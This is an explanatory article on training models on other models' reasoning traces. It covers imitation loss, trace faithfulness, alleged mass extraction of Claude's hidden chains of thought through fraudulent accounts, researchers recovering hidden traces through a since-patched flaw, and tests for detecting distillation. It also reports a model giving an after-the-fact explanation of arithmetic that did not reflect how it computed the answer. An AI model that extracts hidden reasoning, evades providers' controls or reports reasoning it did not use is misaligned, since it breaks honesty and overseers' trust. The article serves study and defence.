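# Training AI models on other models' published reasoning: what imitation of chains of thought transfers

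## What is a reasoning trace, and what does training on one teach?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to select the next one. A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes between a question and its final answer. Researchers first elicited traces with prompts like "Let's think step by step" and found that this improved answers to complex problems. Developers have since built *reasoning models*, which write a trace unprompted, usually between two markers that separate it from the answer. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, report that these traces run to thousands of tokens per question and that much of the text is repetitive.

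When a trace is visible, other developers can train their own models on it. The model that supplies the text is the *teacher*, and the model that learns from it is the *student*. *Trace distillation* means training a student to predict a teacher's traces and answers, token by token. The student may learn a method of solving problems or only a style of writing that resembles one, and the training procedure does little to determine which.

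### One sum, four texts

Take the sum 36 + 59. A reader might see any of these:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 95 |
| Raw trace | 6 and 9 make 15, so the last digit is 5. 3 and 5 make 8. That gives 85. Wait, I left out the 1 from the 15. 3 and 5 and 1 make 9. So 95. |
| Reasoning summary | Added the units, carried the 1, then added the tens. |
| Rationalised trace | 59 is one short of 60. 36 and 60 make 96, and one less is 95. |

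A *raw trace* is the reasoning text as the model produced it, including the false start. A *reasoning summary* is a shorter rewriting that users see instead. In this example, it leaves out the slip to 85 and the correction. A *rationalised trace* is written by a person or model that already had the answer. Its steps may be sound, but the writer did not have to work out that the answer was 95, and readers cannot tell this from the wording.

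Researchers can deliberately produce rationalised traces as training data. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) give a teacher model both a question and its solution and have it write an explanation connecting them. They reward the teacher when its explanation raises the probability that a student model assigns to the solution. Because an explanation could raise that probability by just repeating the solution, they also penalise steps to which the student would assign low probability given only the question.

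Another kind of trace, the *reconstructed trace*, exists because some developers hide their models' raw traces. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a generator that takes a conversation that includes the teacher's visible answer and writes a trace to fit it, in the style of the student's own model family. Such a trace may be useful for training, but it doesn't record how the teacher reached its answer.

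### Reward or imitation

Models learn to write long traces in two ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems itself and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this method in full. The company's experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each question. A program then rewarded each response for a correct final answer and, separately, for putting the trace and the answer between the right markers. The content of the trace did not affect the reward.

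The training step compares each response with the others in its group. A response with reward *r* gets an "advantage" equal to *r* minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 responses have the right format but only four have the right answer, each of those four gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other twelve about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the four correct responses more probable and the tokens in the other twelve less probable. Because every token in a response gets the same advantage, training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct response as much as the step that solved the problem.

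This crude method raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. Responses also grew longer, although the reward had no term for length, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. In one trace, the model stops partway through squaring an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back to the beginning. The traces also drifted between English and Chinese. DeepSeek later added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

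Reinforcement learning at least ties the trace to the outcome, because a habit becomes more common when responses containing it tend to end correctly, though some of these habits may not help produce the correct answers. But the model must succeed sometimes. If all 16 responses are wrong in the same way, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Cetin and colleagues give this as a reason why small models often do better on the second route, imitation of a stronger model that has already been through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained its smaller student models that way. Many developers combine the two, using imitation first to establish the format and reinforcement learning afterwards.

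To produce traces for imitation, a teacher model works through problems with known solutions, and developers keep the responses whose final answer is right. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) describe this standard recipe in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. Because the filter checks only the final answer, it keeps traces that contain a mistake but reach the right answer by luck. The student model could in principle learn from the teacher's full probability distribution at each token, which carries more information than the one token the teacher wrote. But Kajitsuka and co-authors point out that proprietary models often don't expose those probabilities, and that different model families split text into tokens differently. Training on plain text avoids both problems, so a published trace is enough to train on.

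### The imitation loss

Training adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss. For trace distillation it is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the question, and *y*₁ to *y*_T are the tokens of the teacher's trace followed by those of its answer. *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. The logarithm is natural, so a token adds nothing to the loss when *p* is 1 and adds a lot when *p* is small.

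Suppose the whole target is four tokens long: three of trace, "carry the 1", and then the answer, "95".

| Teacher's token | Student's probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| carry | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 95 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.09, and −log 0.09 is about 2.41, the sum of the last column. Training pushes hardest on the token to which the student assigned the lowest probability, here "95".

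Suppose the teacher mistakenly writes "carry the 2". If the student gives "2" a probability of 0.8 and the other probabilities stay the same, the loss is still 2.41, because the formula has no term for whether the trace is true.

No term in the loss measures whether the answer depends on the trace. The student's probability of 0.25 for "95" might come from working through the carried 1 or straight from the question, and the loss would be the same. Training does indirectly encourage using the trace when a question is too hard to answer at a glance, because a student that draws on the preceding steps will predict the answer better and so have a lower loss. This pressure nearly vanishes on easy questions. It also comes from the answer's terms, which make up only about 0.2% of the sum when the trace has 5,000 tokens and the answer has ten.

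In the table, the loss on the word "the" is three times the loss on the digit, although a student that would have written "carry 1" has made no arithmetical error. *RASFT* (2026) notes that the standard loss trains the student to imitate every token of the response equally, even though the response is only one of many possible routes to the solution. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance*, studied this effect in a related training method that also works token by token. They found that about 30% of the tokens with a high loss were at points where student and teacher did not really diverge, and many of these were differences of wording. Suppressing the training signal on such tokens raised average accuracy only from 47.8% to 48.2%, so training on them may be mostly harmless. Accuracy reached 52.2% when they located the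 points where the two models' reasoning did diverge and spread the teacher's guidance over the tokens that followed.

A student will also learn defects that no one meant to teach. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment with students that learned to operate websites. A student trained on the teacher's full traces completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark for such agents, while one trained without traces completed 33.6%. Shortened traces were worse than none. The student completed 31.0% of the tasks when each block of reasoning was cut at 500 characters, and 26.8% when it was cut at 250. The paper's explanation is that the student learned to break off mid-thought. That fits the formula, because when the target text stops abruptly, the student lowers its loss by stopping abruptly too.

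Developers can choose which tokens the training loss applies to. *EKLAV* (2026) keeps the teacher's trace in the training text but applies the loss only to the answer, so the student conditions on the reasoning without having to reproduce it. Developers can also leave traces out of the training text entirely. A reasoning model fine-tuned this way can stop writing traces, a failure that *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) tracks by counting how often the model still produces a complete, non-empty trace.

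In *on-policy distillation*, the student rather than the teacher writes the response, and the teacher scores each token by the probability it would have given that token at that point. Training then moves the student's probability for each token toward the teacher's.

The method is attractive because it corrects the student in situations the student actually reaches. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares ordinary distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice ends up in. The method is still imitation, since an exact copy of the teacher would do best on its objective, as *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) observes. It also doesn't check whether the student's answers are true. In an example from the Thinking Machines post, a student treats a question about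 ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores penalise the phrases that led the student astray but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student has written, which a developer with only someone else's published traces does not have.

### Valid, functional, faithful

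*Trace validity* is whether the steps in a trace are correct and follow from one another. It is a property of the text, so one can check it without knowing anything about the model. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying an agent's tool calls, over judgements of plausibility. Correct arithmetic alone does not make a trace valid. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a step that adds 42 to 16 when no earlier step explains where the 42 came from.

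*Functional reasoning* is intermediate text that the model's answer depends on and that helps it solve new problems. Whether text qualifies depends on both the text and the model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes functional reasoning as a path from the prompt through the trace to the answer, and warns that a trace can closely match the answer even when the model answers directly from the prompt. *Surface imitation* is text that has the vocabulary, length and layout of reasoning but does not contribute to the answer.

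A trace has *faithfulness* if it reports what actually drove the answer. Under the usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg in 2020, a faithful account "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes this definition and notes that a trace can fall short by including something that was not part of the reasoning or by omitting something that mattered to the answer. Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, which can give conflicting results on the same data.

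A trace can be faithful even when its reasoning is wrong. If a model forgets to carry the 1 in an addition, writes "that gives 85" and answers 85 for that reason, the trace is invalid but accurately shows why the model gave that answer.

The steps a model describes can also be valid without having influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing out steps. One pathway estimated the total, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1. Every step of that explanation is valid, but the model gave it after answering, so it is not strictly a trace and could hardly have influenced the answer. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from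 explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early a model's final answer can be detected in a reasoning trace. They trained small classifiers to predict the answer from the model's internal activations, interrupted traces to make the model answer immediately, and had a second model look for a committed answer in the text alone. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, DeepSeek-R1's final answer was often detectable almost from the start, well before the text revealed it. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the answer became detectable in the activations and in the text at nearly the same pace. Stopping traces once the classifier was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux at similar accuracy, so most of that text probably contributed little to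 the answer. Early detection alone would not prove this.

Model size also matters. In the smallest of DeepSeek-R1's distilled students, with 1.5 billion parameters, the classifier began near chance on the same recall questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The researchers suggest that larger models have more of the knowledge stored in their weights. A small student may need written steps that contribute little to its teacher's answer.

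## How do published traces reach other models' training data?

A developer that owns the teacher has the easiest access to its traces, because it can read them raw whether or not it publishes them. It also has the teacher's token probabilities, so it can use on-policy distillation as well as plain imitation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as a common stage in building this year's leading models. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics or code, and then distilled the experts into one model. NVIDIA used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The teachers in these pipelines are usually no bigger than the student. They are copies of the same base model, trained further in one domain with reinforcement learning.

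Alibaba used the older arrangement, with a large teacher and small students, for Qwen3. It reported that this took roughly a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. A model can also be its own teacher. For Composer 2.5, the coding company Cursor puts a hint about the desired behaviour into the model's context, then trains the model without the hint to match the probabilities it gave with the hint.

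Outsiders can generate traces for training themselves when the teacher model is openly released. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that permits training on the model's output, and anyone who runs R1 can see its raw traces. DeepSeek itself used R1's traces to train small versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

### Datasets and web pages

Many developers use traces that someone else has already collected, so they never run the teacher themselves. Bespoke-Stratos-17k and OpenThoughts-114k, both from early 2025, contain about 17,000 and 114,000 examples with traces from DeepSeek-R1. Both datasets exclude traces whose final answers failed a check. A successor to OpenThoughts-114k, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, is about ten times as large, and its traces come from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba.

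A useful dataset can be much smaller than that. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in November 2024. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. This reuse also makes influence hard to trace, because a model trained on those examples has learned from both o1 and GPT-4o mini, and any model later trained on its outputs will have learned from them too.

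Traces also end up on ordinary web pages when people post model output in forums or developers share logs of their sessions with AI agents. A company that gathers web text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, may collect these traces without deciding to distil anyone's model. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found 315,320 reasoning blocks from closed models in public repositories.

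Those blocks were encrypted, however. Closed-model providers return the raw trace to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue its reasoning. A pretraining crawl that included these logs would collect the readable parts of the session and a lot of meaningless characters. Readable traces on the web come mainly from open models and from people who asked a closed model to write out its steps. The count of public logs also shows only that the material is available. Measuring its use in training directly would require counting reasoning-style text in the corpora that developers train on.

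### Collection through paid services

Providers of closed models allege that competitors have bought access under false identities and collected millions of outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

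The companies wanted different things from Claude. Anthropic says that MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use, and that it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which can supply rewards for reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to explain the reasoning behind completed answers, which produces rationalised traces. Moonshot had broader interests, and in a later phase it tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's own traces.

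By September, the alleged numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning text from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on software engineering and long agent tasks |
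| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Claude's reasoning traces, partly from requests by Moonshot's own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Traces from Claude Opus, including on customers' coding sessions |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Traces from Claude Opus 4.8, and help with cleaning and grading data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Claude's responses to sessions that Xiaomi's users had held with its MiMo models |

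The table counts exchanges, each one request and one response, rather than traces. Anthropic says most of the exchanges it attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up text Zhipu had already collected. Xiaomi also used Claude to judge answers and to rebuild the coding environments in which its users had been working. The counts cover different periods, so they don't show which company collected fastest. Even if only a small fraction of the exchanges produced traces, that would be a lot of training data. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges are about 200 times the number of examples in OpenThoughts-114k.

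Some of the questions came from real users. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's responses as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with users of coding tools. SenseTime, another of the seven, had bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that resell access to Claude. So a developer's training set can contain Claude's output even if the developer never queried Claude.

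OpenAI made its own accusation in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity started low on July 1 and spiked on July 24 and 25, when OpenAI logged 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, all following a pattern meant to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI said these attempts were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. The Tribune reports that OpenAI then found related prompts across more than 15,000 users and had shut the activity down by July 28. OpenAI attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot but said it was unclear whether one actor was behind all the activity it saw. Its claim is weaker than Anthropic's about both who was responsible and how much data they got.

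In July, before either September account, Moonshot denied that one model, Kimi K3, came from distillation. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had said that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable to help develop it (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and Kimi K3 launched on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

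He has a point about Fable 5. A developer could add some new data in the final weeks of training, but two weeks is very little time for one teacher model to account for most of a model's ability. But the timing doesn't answer the charge that Moonshot learned from older Claude models. Anthropic had already reported Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in February, and it said in September that Moonshot had drawn mostly on Opus.

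### Can the student's own text give it away?

A provider can use its logs to show that someone collected data. For example, Anthropic says it matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But the logs don't show what the collector later trained on, and outsiders can't inspect them. The alternative is to examine the model suspected of being trained on the data.

The crudest test is to ask the student model what it is. Soon after Kimi K3 came out, a screenshot circulated of it introducing itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed many of its responses and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that Kimi K3's training data contained a lot of text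 in which an assistant calls itself Claude. The finding doesn't show whether that text came from Moonshot's own queries, a vendor or the open web, or whether it included any reasoning traces.

A more exacting test is membership inference, which looks for texts that a model predicts suspiciously well. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so the tester needs a baseline. Panfilov and colleagues note that one recent such method requires the student's token probabilities and an earlier version of the same student. They didn't have that much access, so they devised a behavioural test instead.

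The researchers had hidden traces from two closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which outsiders usually lack. They had recovered them through a security flaw that the providers have since patched. In the main comparison, six open models worked through 90 problems, 78 in programming and 12 in competition mathematics. Each model attempted each problem four times from scratch and four times after the researchers had written the first four words of its trace. Those words came from Opus's trace for the same problem, from Sol's, from a trace by Moonshot's older model Kimi K2.5, or from the model's own earlier attempt. The model then continued freely. The researchers reasoned that if a model had trained on Opus's traces, a few of Opus's words might be enough to make it write like Opus.

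To measure resemblance, the researchers deleted the four borrowed words and trained a simple classifier to tell two sets of traces apart by how often each used particular strings of three to five characters. They tested the classifier only on problems it had not trained on. Its score is the chance that it correctly ranks two traces, one from each set. A score of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is guessing. A fall in the score means the open model now writes more like the closed one.

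The score fell in only three cases in which a model got words from Opus or Sol and the researchers compared it with that same source:

| Open model | Source of the four words | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.97 | 0.93 |

GLM-5.2 is from Zhipu. The two older Kimi models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, did not move toward either source.

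The shifts are small. The Indian Express reported that for certain prompts Kimi K3's output was strikingly similar to the hidden traces, but at a score of 0.97 the classifier still ranks 97 pairs in 100 correctly. One control result also counts against the idea that Opus's words have a special effect. Four words from Kimi K2.5 lowered Kimi K3's score against Opus to 0.96, which brought it slightly closer to Opus than Opus's own words did.

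The choice of phrases is more informative. For each set of traces, the researchers listed the 40 words and short phrases that most distinguished it. The lists for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 included none of Opus's characteristic phrases without borrowed words, but 12 and 15 respectively with borrowed words, many of them variations on "hmm, let me reconsider". Kimi K3's list also included 12 of Sol's phrases without prompting. The lists count overlapping phrases separately, so one habit can fill several places, and these numbers reflect a few shared mannerisms.

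Opening with Opus's four words also shortened the traces. Kimi K3's median fell from 5,700 tokens to 2,500, and GLM-5.2's from 17,600 to 7,800. Opus's own median was 1,100. The four words contain no instruction about length, so the models must have associated that style of opening with shorter reasoning. But opening words from Kimi K2.5 also lowered the two medians, to 3,500 and 10,100 tokens, so part of the effect is not specific to Opus.

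### The answers moved more than the traces

In a separate experiment on visible answers, the researchers gave Kimi K3 the first 1% of Opus's trace for each of 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. Kimi K3 wrote the rest of the trace and the whole answer. The researchers then measured how many words and short phrases its answer shared with the opening of Opus's answer, taking the best match from batches of up to 100 attempts.

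The overlap rose from 0.16 to 0.31 on science and mathematics questions and from 0.20 to 0.29 on the others. It went up for 29 of the 30 questions. Inkling barely changed when given the same treatment. To test whether Kimi K3 simply picks up the style of whatever text it gets, the researchers also gave it openings from Inkling's traces. Its answers did not become significantly more like Inkling's.

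They then asked whether Kimi K3 had memorised any of this text. If a model has probability *p* of producing a given passage in one attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Kimi K3 would need around 10 billion attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of Opus's reasoning, which rules out practical word-for-word memorisation. For 16 tokens of Opus's visible answer, after the first 1% of the trace, it would need about 400,000 attempts, while Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would need more than 100 trillion. On ten competition mathematics problems, Kimi K3 could reproduce 16 tokens of Sol's answer in as few as 100 attempts, even when it had only its own reasoning to go on, and no other model tested came close.

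So the link between Kimi K3 and Opus is strongest in the text that every Anthropic customer can read. One would expect this from training on Claude's answers, whether or not the data also included hidden traces.

Panfilov and colleagues rightly caution that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". They used only a few problems, mostly from well-known benchmarks, and their copies of the hidden traces may contain errors. They also ran the open models through outside hosting services, whose settings they did not control.

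### Other ways to end up sounding alike

Two models can resemble each other even if neither company took anything from the other. Both may have trained on the same public solutions, forum posts and session logs. If those logs contain Claude's answers, a developer that scraped the web would get some of Claude's phrasing.

One model can also influence another through a third. OpenAI alleged in 2025 that DeepSeek had copied one of OpenAI's models to build R1. According to Just Security, OpenAI later told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model output for distillation. If R1 learned to reason from that output, then everyone who trained a model on a public dataset of R1's traces, as DeepSeek permits, has inherited something from OpenAI without ever contacting it.

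Models can develop some habits without learning them from another model, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did when it started using "wait" during reinforcement learning. Shared subject matter also produces overlap in wording. After Opus's four words, Kimi K2.6 had more characteristic phrases in common with the older Kimi K2.5, but those phrases were mathematical notation.

None of this explains the pattern across models very well. Reinforcement learning and common web data should affect Inkling too, yet its answers hardly moved. The two models that did shift toward Opus came from Moonshot and Zhipu, both of which Anthropic accused a month later of harvesting Opus's traces. This makes direct training on Claude's output more likely, at least for Kimi K3. For GLM-5.2, there was little time for such training, because the Zhipu exchanges that Anthropic counted took place in June and July and the researchers'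 paper is from August. The comparison also included no recent model from Alibaba, the company with by far the largest alleged campaign.

### How much of China's progress does it explain?

In September, three US agencies (the NSA, FBI and CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of collecting American models' output on an industrial scale, including by trying to extract chains of thought (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to the misuse of accounts and the evasion of providers' controls. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis (The Insider, *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*). In July, China's foreign ministry had credited the country's AI progress to "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China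 says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*).

The accusation that companies collected data is easier to support than the claim that the data explains their progress. Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid advances of the companies it accused "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In September, it added that distillation had produced significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. This is evidence that the data could have helped a great deal, but how much it did help depends on what else went into the models, which Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, and a political one, since it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for them.

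In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions on the companies involved but describe the amount of capability that distillation transfers as "unclear and disputed". They point out that another model's output can interact unpredictably with the rest of a developer's training data and doesn't always produce a better model. They think Chinese companies make real advances of their own, but that distillation makes those companies look more independent than they are. Reuters likewise concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a cheaper model but can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for computing power.

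The AI experts whom Shen cites went further and called the White House's accusation against Moonshot political, citing a lack of evidence. That was a fair complaint in July. The August comparison and the September reports have since made it hard to argue that Moonshot took nothing from Claude, but they don't show how much it benefited. The cleanest way to measure the benefit would be to train Kimi K3 twice, with and without the disputed data, which only Moonshot can do.

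## How much does a student gain from a teacher's traces?

Outsiders can't retrain Kimi K3 without the disputed data, but researchers have run this kind of comparison many times on smaller models, with traces from open teachers. In an early large test, from January 2025, DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 samples and trained six open models on them, making two or three passes through the data. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the R1 project as a case study, reports about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, on tasks such as writing and role-playing. DeepSeek did not train the students with reinforcement learning, although it expected that doing so would have raised their scores substantially.

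The table gives percentages from *DeepSeek-R1*. LiveCodeBench consists of contest programming problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model that doesn't write long traces.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
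| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

The smallest student beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet at competition mathematics but scored only about half as high as Claude on graduate-level science, where guessing among four options would score 25%. Long, careful working helps with competition problems, which require relatively few facts. The science questions require many facts, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters can't store very many. These scores measure how well the students did after training, not how much they gained from it, and their starting points differed. For example, the two smallest Qwen students were built on versions that Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics.

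### Distillation against reinforcement learning

To test whether the smaller models needed a teacher, DeepSeek also trained the base model of its 32B Qwen student with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of distillation. This model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distilled one, and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, against 57.2%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that surpassing the best existing models may still take larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

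Training a student on a teacher's traces is economical only if someone else has paid for the teacher. DeepSeek reports that R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero took about 147,000 GPU hours, including 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. A developer who downloads published traces pays for none of this.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a test by Mistral in which a distilled 24B model averaged 60.7 and its counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.9. By contrast, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a 32B Qwen model trained on only 920 R1 solutions to old AIME problems beat models trained with reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems.

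Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with both methods on the same questions. Reinforcement learning usually did better than distillation, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning outperformed either alone. Their main teacher was a 14B model far weaker than R1, which probably explains much of the disagreement. R1, unlike a mediocre teacher, gives its student solutions that a 32B model would rarely find by trial and error.

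### How few examples are enough?

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 17,000 R1 traces of Bespoke-Stratos-17k. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, or from 5 to 17 of the 30 problems. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6%. The student gained less on benchmarks where it had started higher, improving by 6.0 points on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier problems, and by 8.1 on LiveCodeBench. When the researchers varied the amount of data from 4,000 to 64,000 traces, about 16,000 were enough to raise the average over five benchmarks from 54.2 to 69.4, though more data still helped.

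The student didn't have to change much either. The researchers repeated the training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix *W* of the model and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *d*, with *r* much smaller than *d*. For *d* = 5,000 and *r* = 64, *B* and *A* together contain 640,000 numbers, about 2.6% of the 25 million in *W*. In the experiments the proportion was under 5%, and the student did about as well as with full training. With 17,000 traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, for instance, both versions scored 33.3% on AIME. Earlier research had found LoRA clearly worse than full training on tasks that require a lot of new knowledge, so the result suggests that the student was not absorbing much new knowledge from the traces.

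After training on about 4,600 long traces from QwQ, the model averaged 15,902 tokens per AIME problem, up from 825, and scored 40.0%. Training on conventional short solutions instead lowered its AIME score to 13.3% and its MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%, so training on correct worked solutions alone can apparently make a capable model worse.

### Was the ability already there?

These results suggest an *elicitation hypothesis*, in which the student already had most of the knowledge and skill it needed, and the traces taught it to use them by writing at length, checking its work and trying another approach when stuck. Li and colleagues' finding that students still learn well from traces with many errors also suggests this.

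Their most direct evidence comes from letting the untrained model try each problem repeatedly. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Training could therefore produce a large gain by making the successful approach more frequent, without teaching any new mathematics.

The researchers sampled up to 128 answers to each olympiad-level problem in OlympiadBench and counted the problem as solved if any answer was right. After training, a student's single answer did about as well as the best of 2 to 16 answers before training. Models that benefited little from extra attempts also benefited little from training on traces. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts at each, and fine-tuning barely improved it.

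DeepSeek's reinforcement learning experiments fit too, because that method trains a model only on its own text. Recent base models may have already seen reasoning traces in their pretraining data, so DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

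If distillation only elicited abilities the student already had, though, it shouldn't help with problems the student would fail however often it tried, and the gains should level off after a modest number of examples. The evidence goes partly against both predictions. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation raised the share of problems a model could solve within many attempts, more than reinforcement learning did. This isn't decisive, because a solution that went from appearing once in 10,000 attempts to once in 100 would look new in such a test.

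The evidence on data size is stronger. Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on R1 traces for randomly chosen questions from a broad collection:

| Training examples | GPQA-Diamond (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.0 | 49.1 |
| 1,000 | 37.1 | 57.8 |
| 10,000 | 37.6 | 61.3 |
| 100,000 | 42.5 | 67.5 |
| 500,000 | 48.3 | 72.3 |

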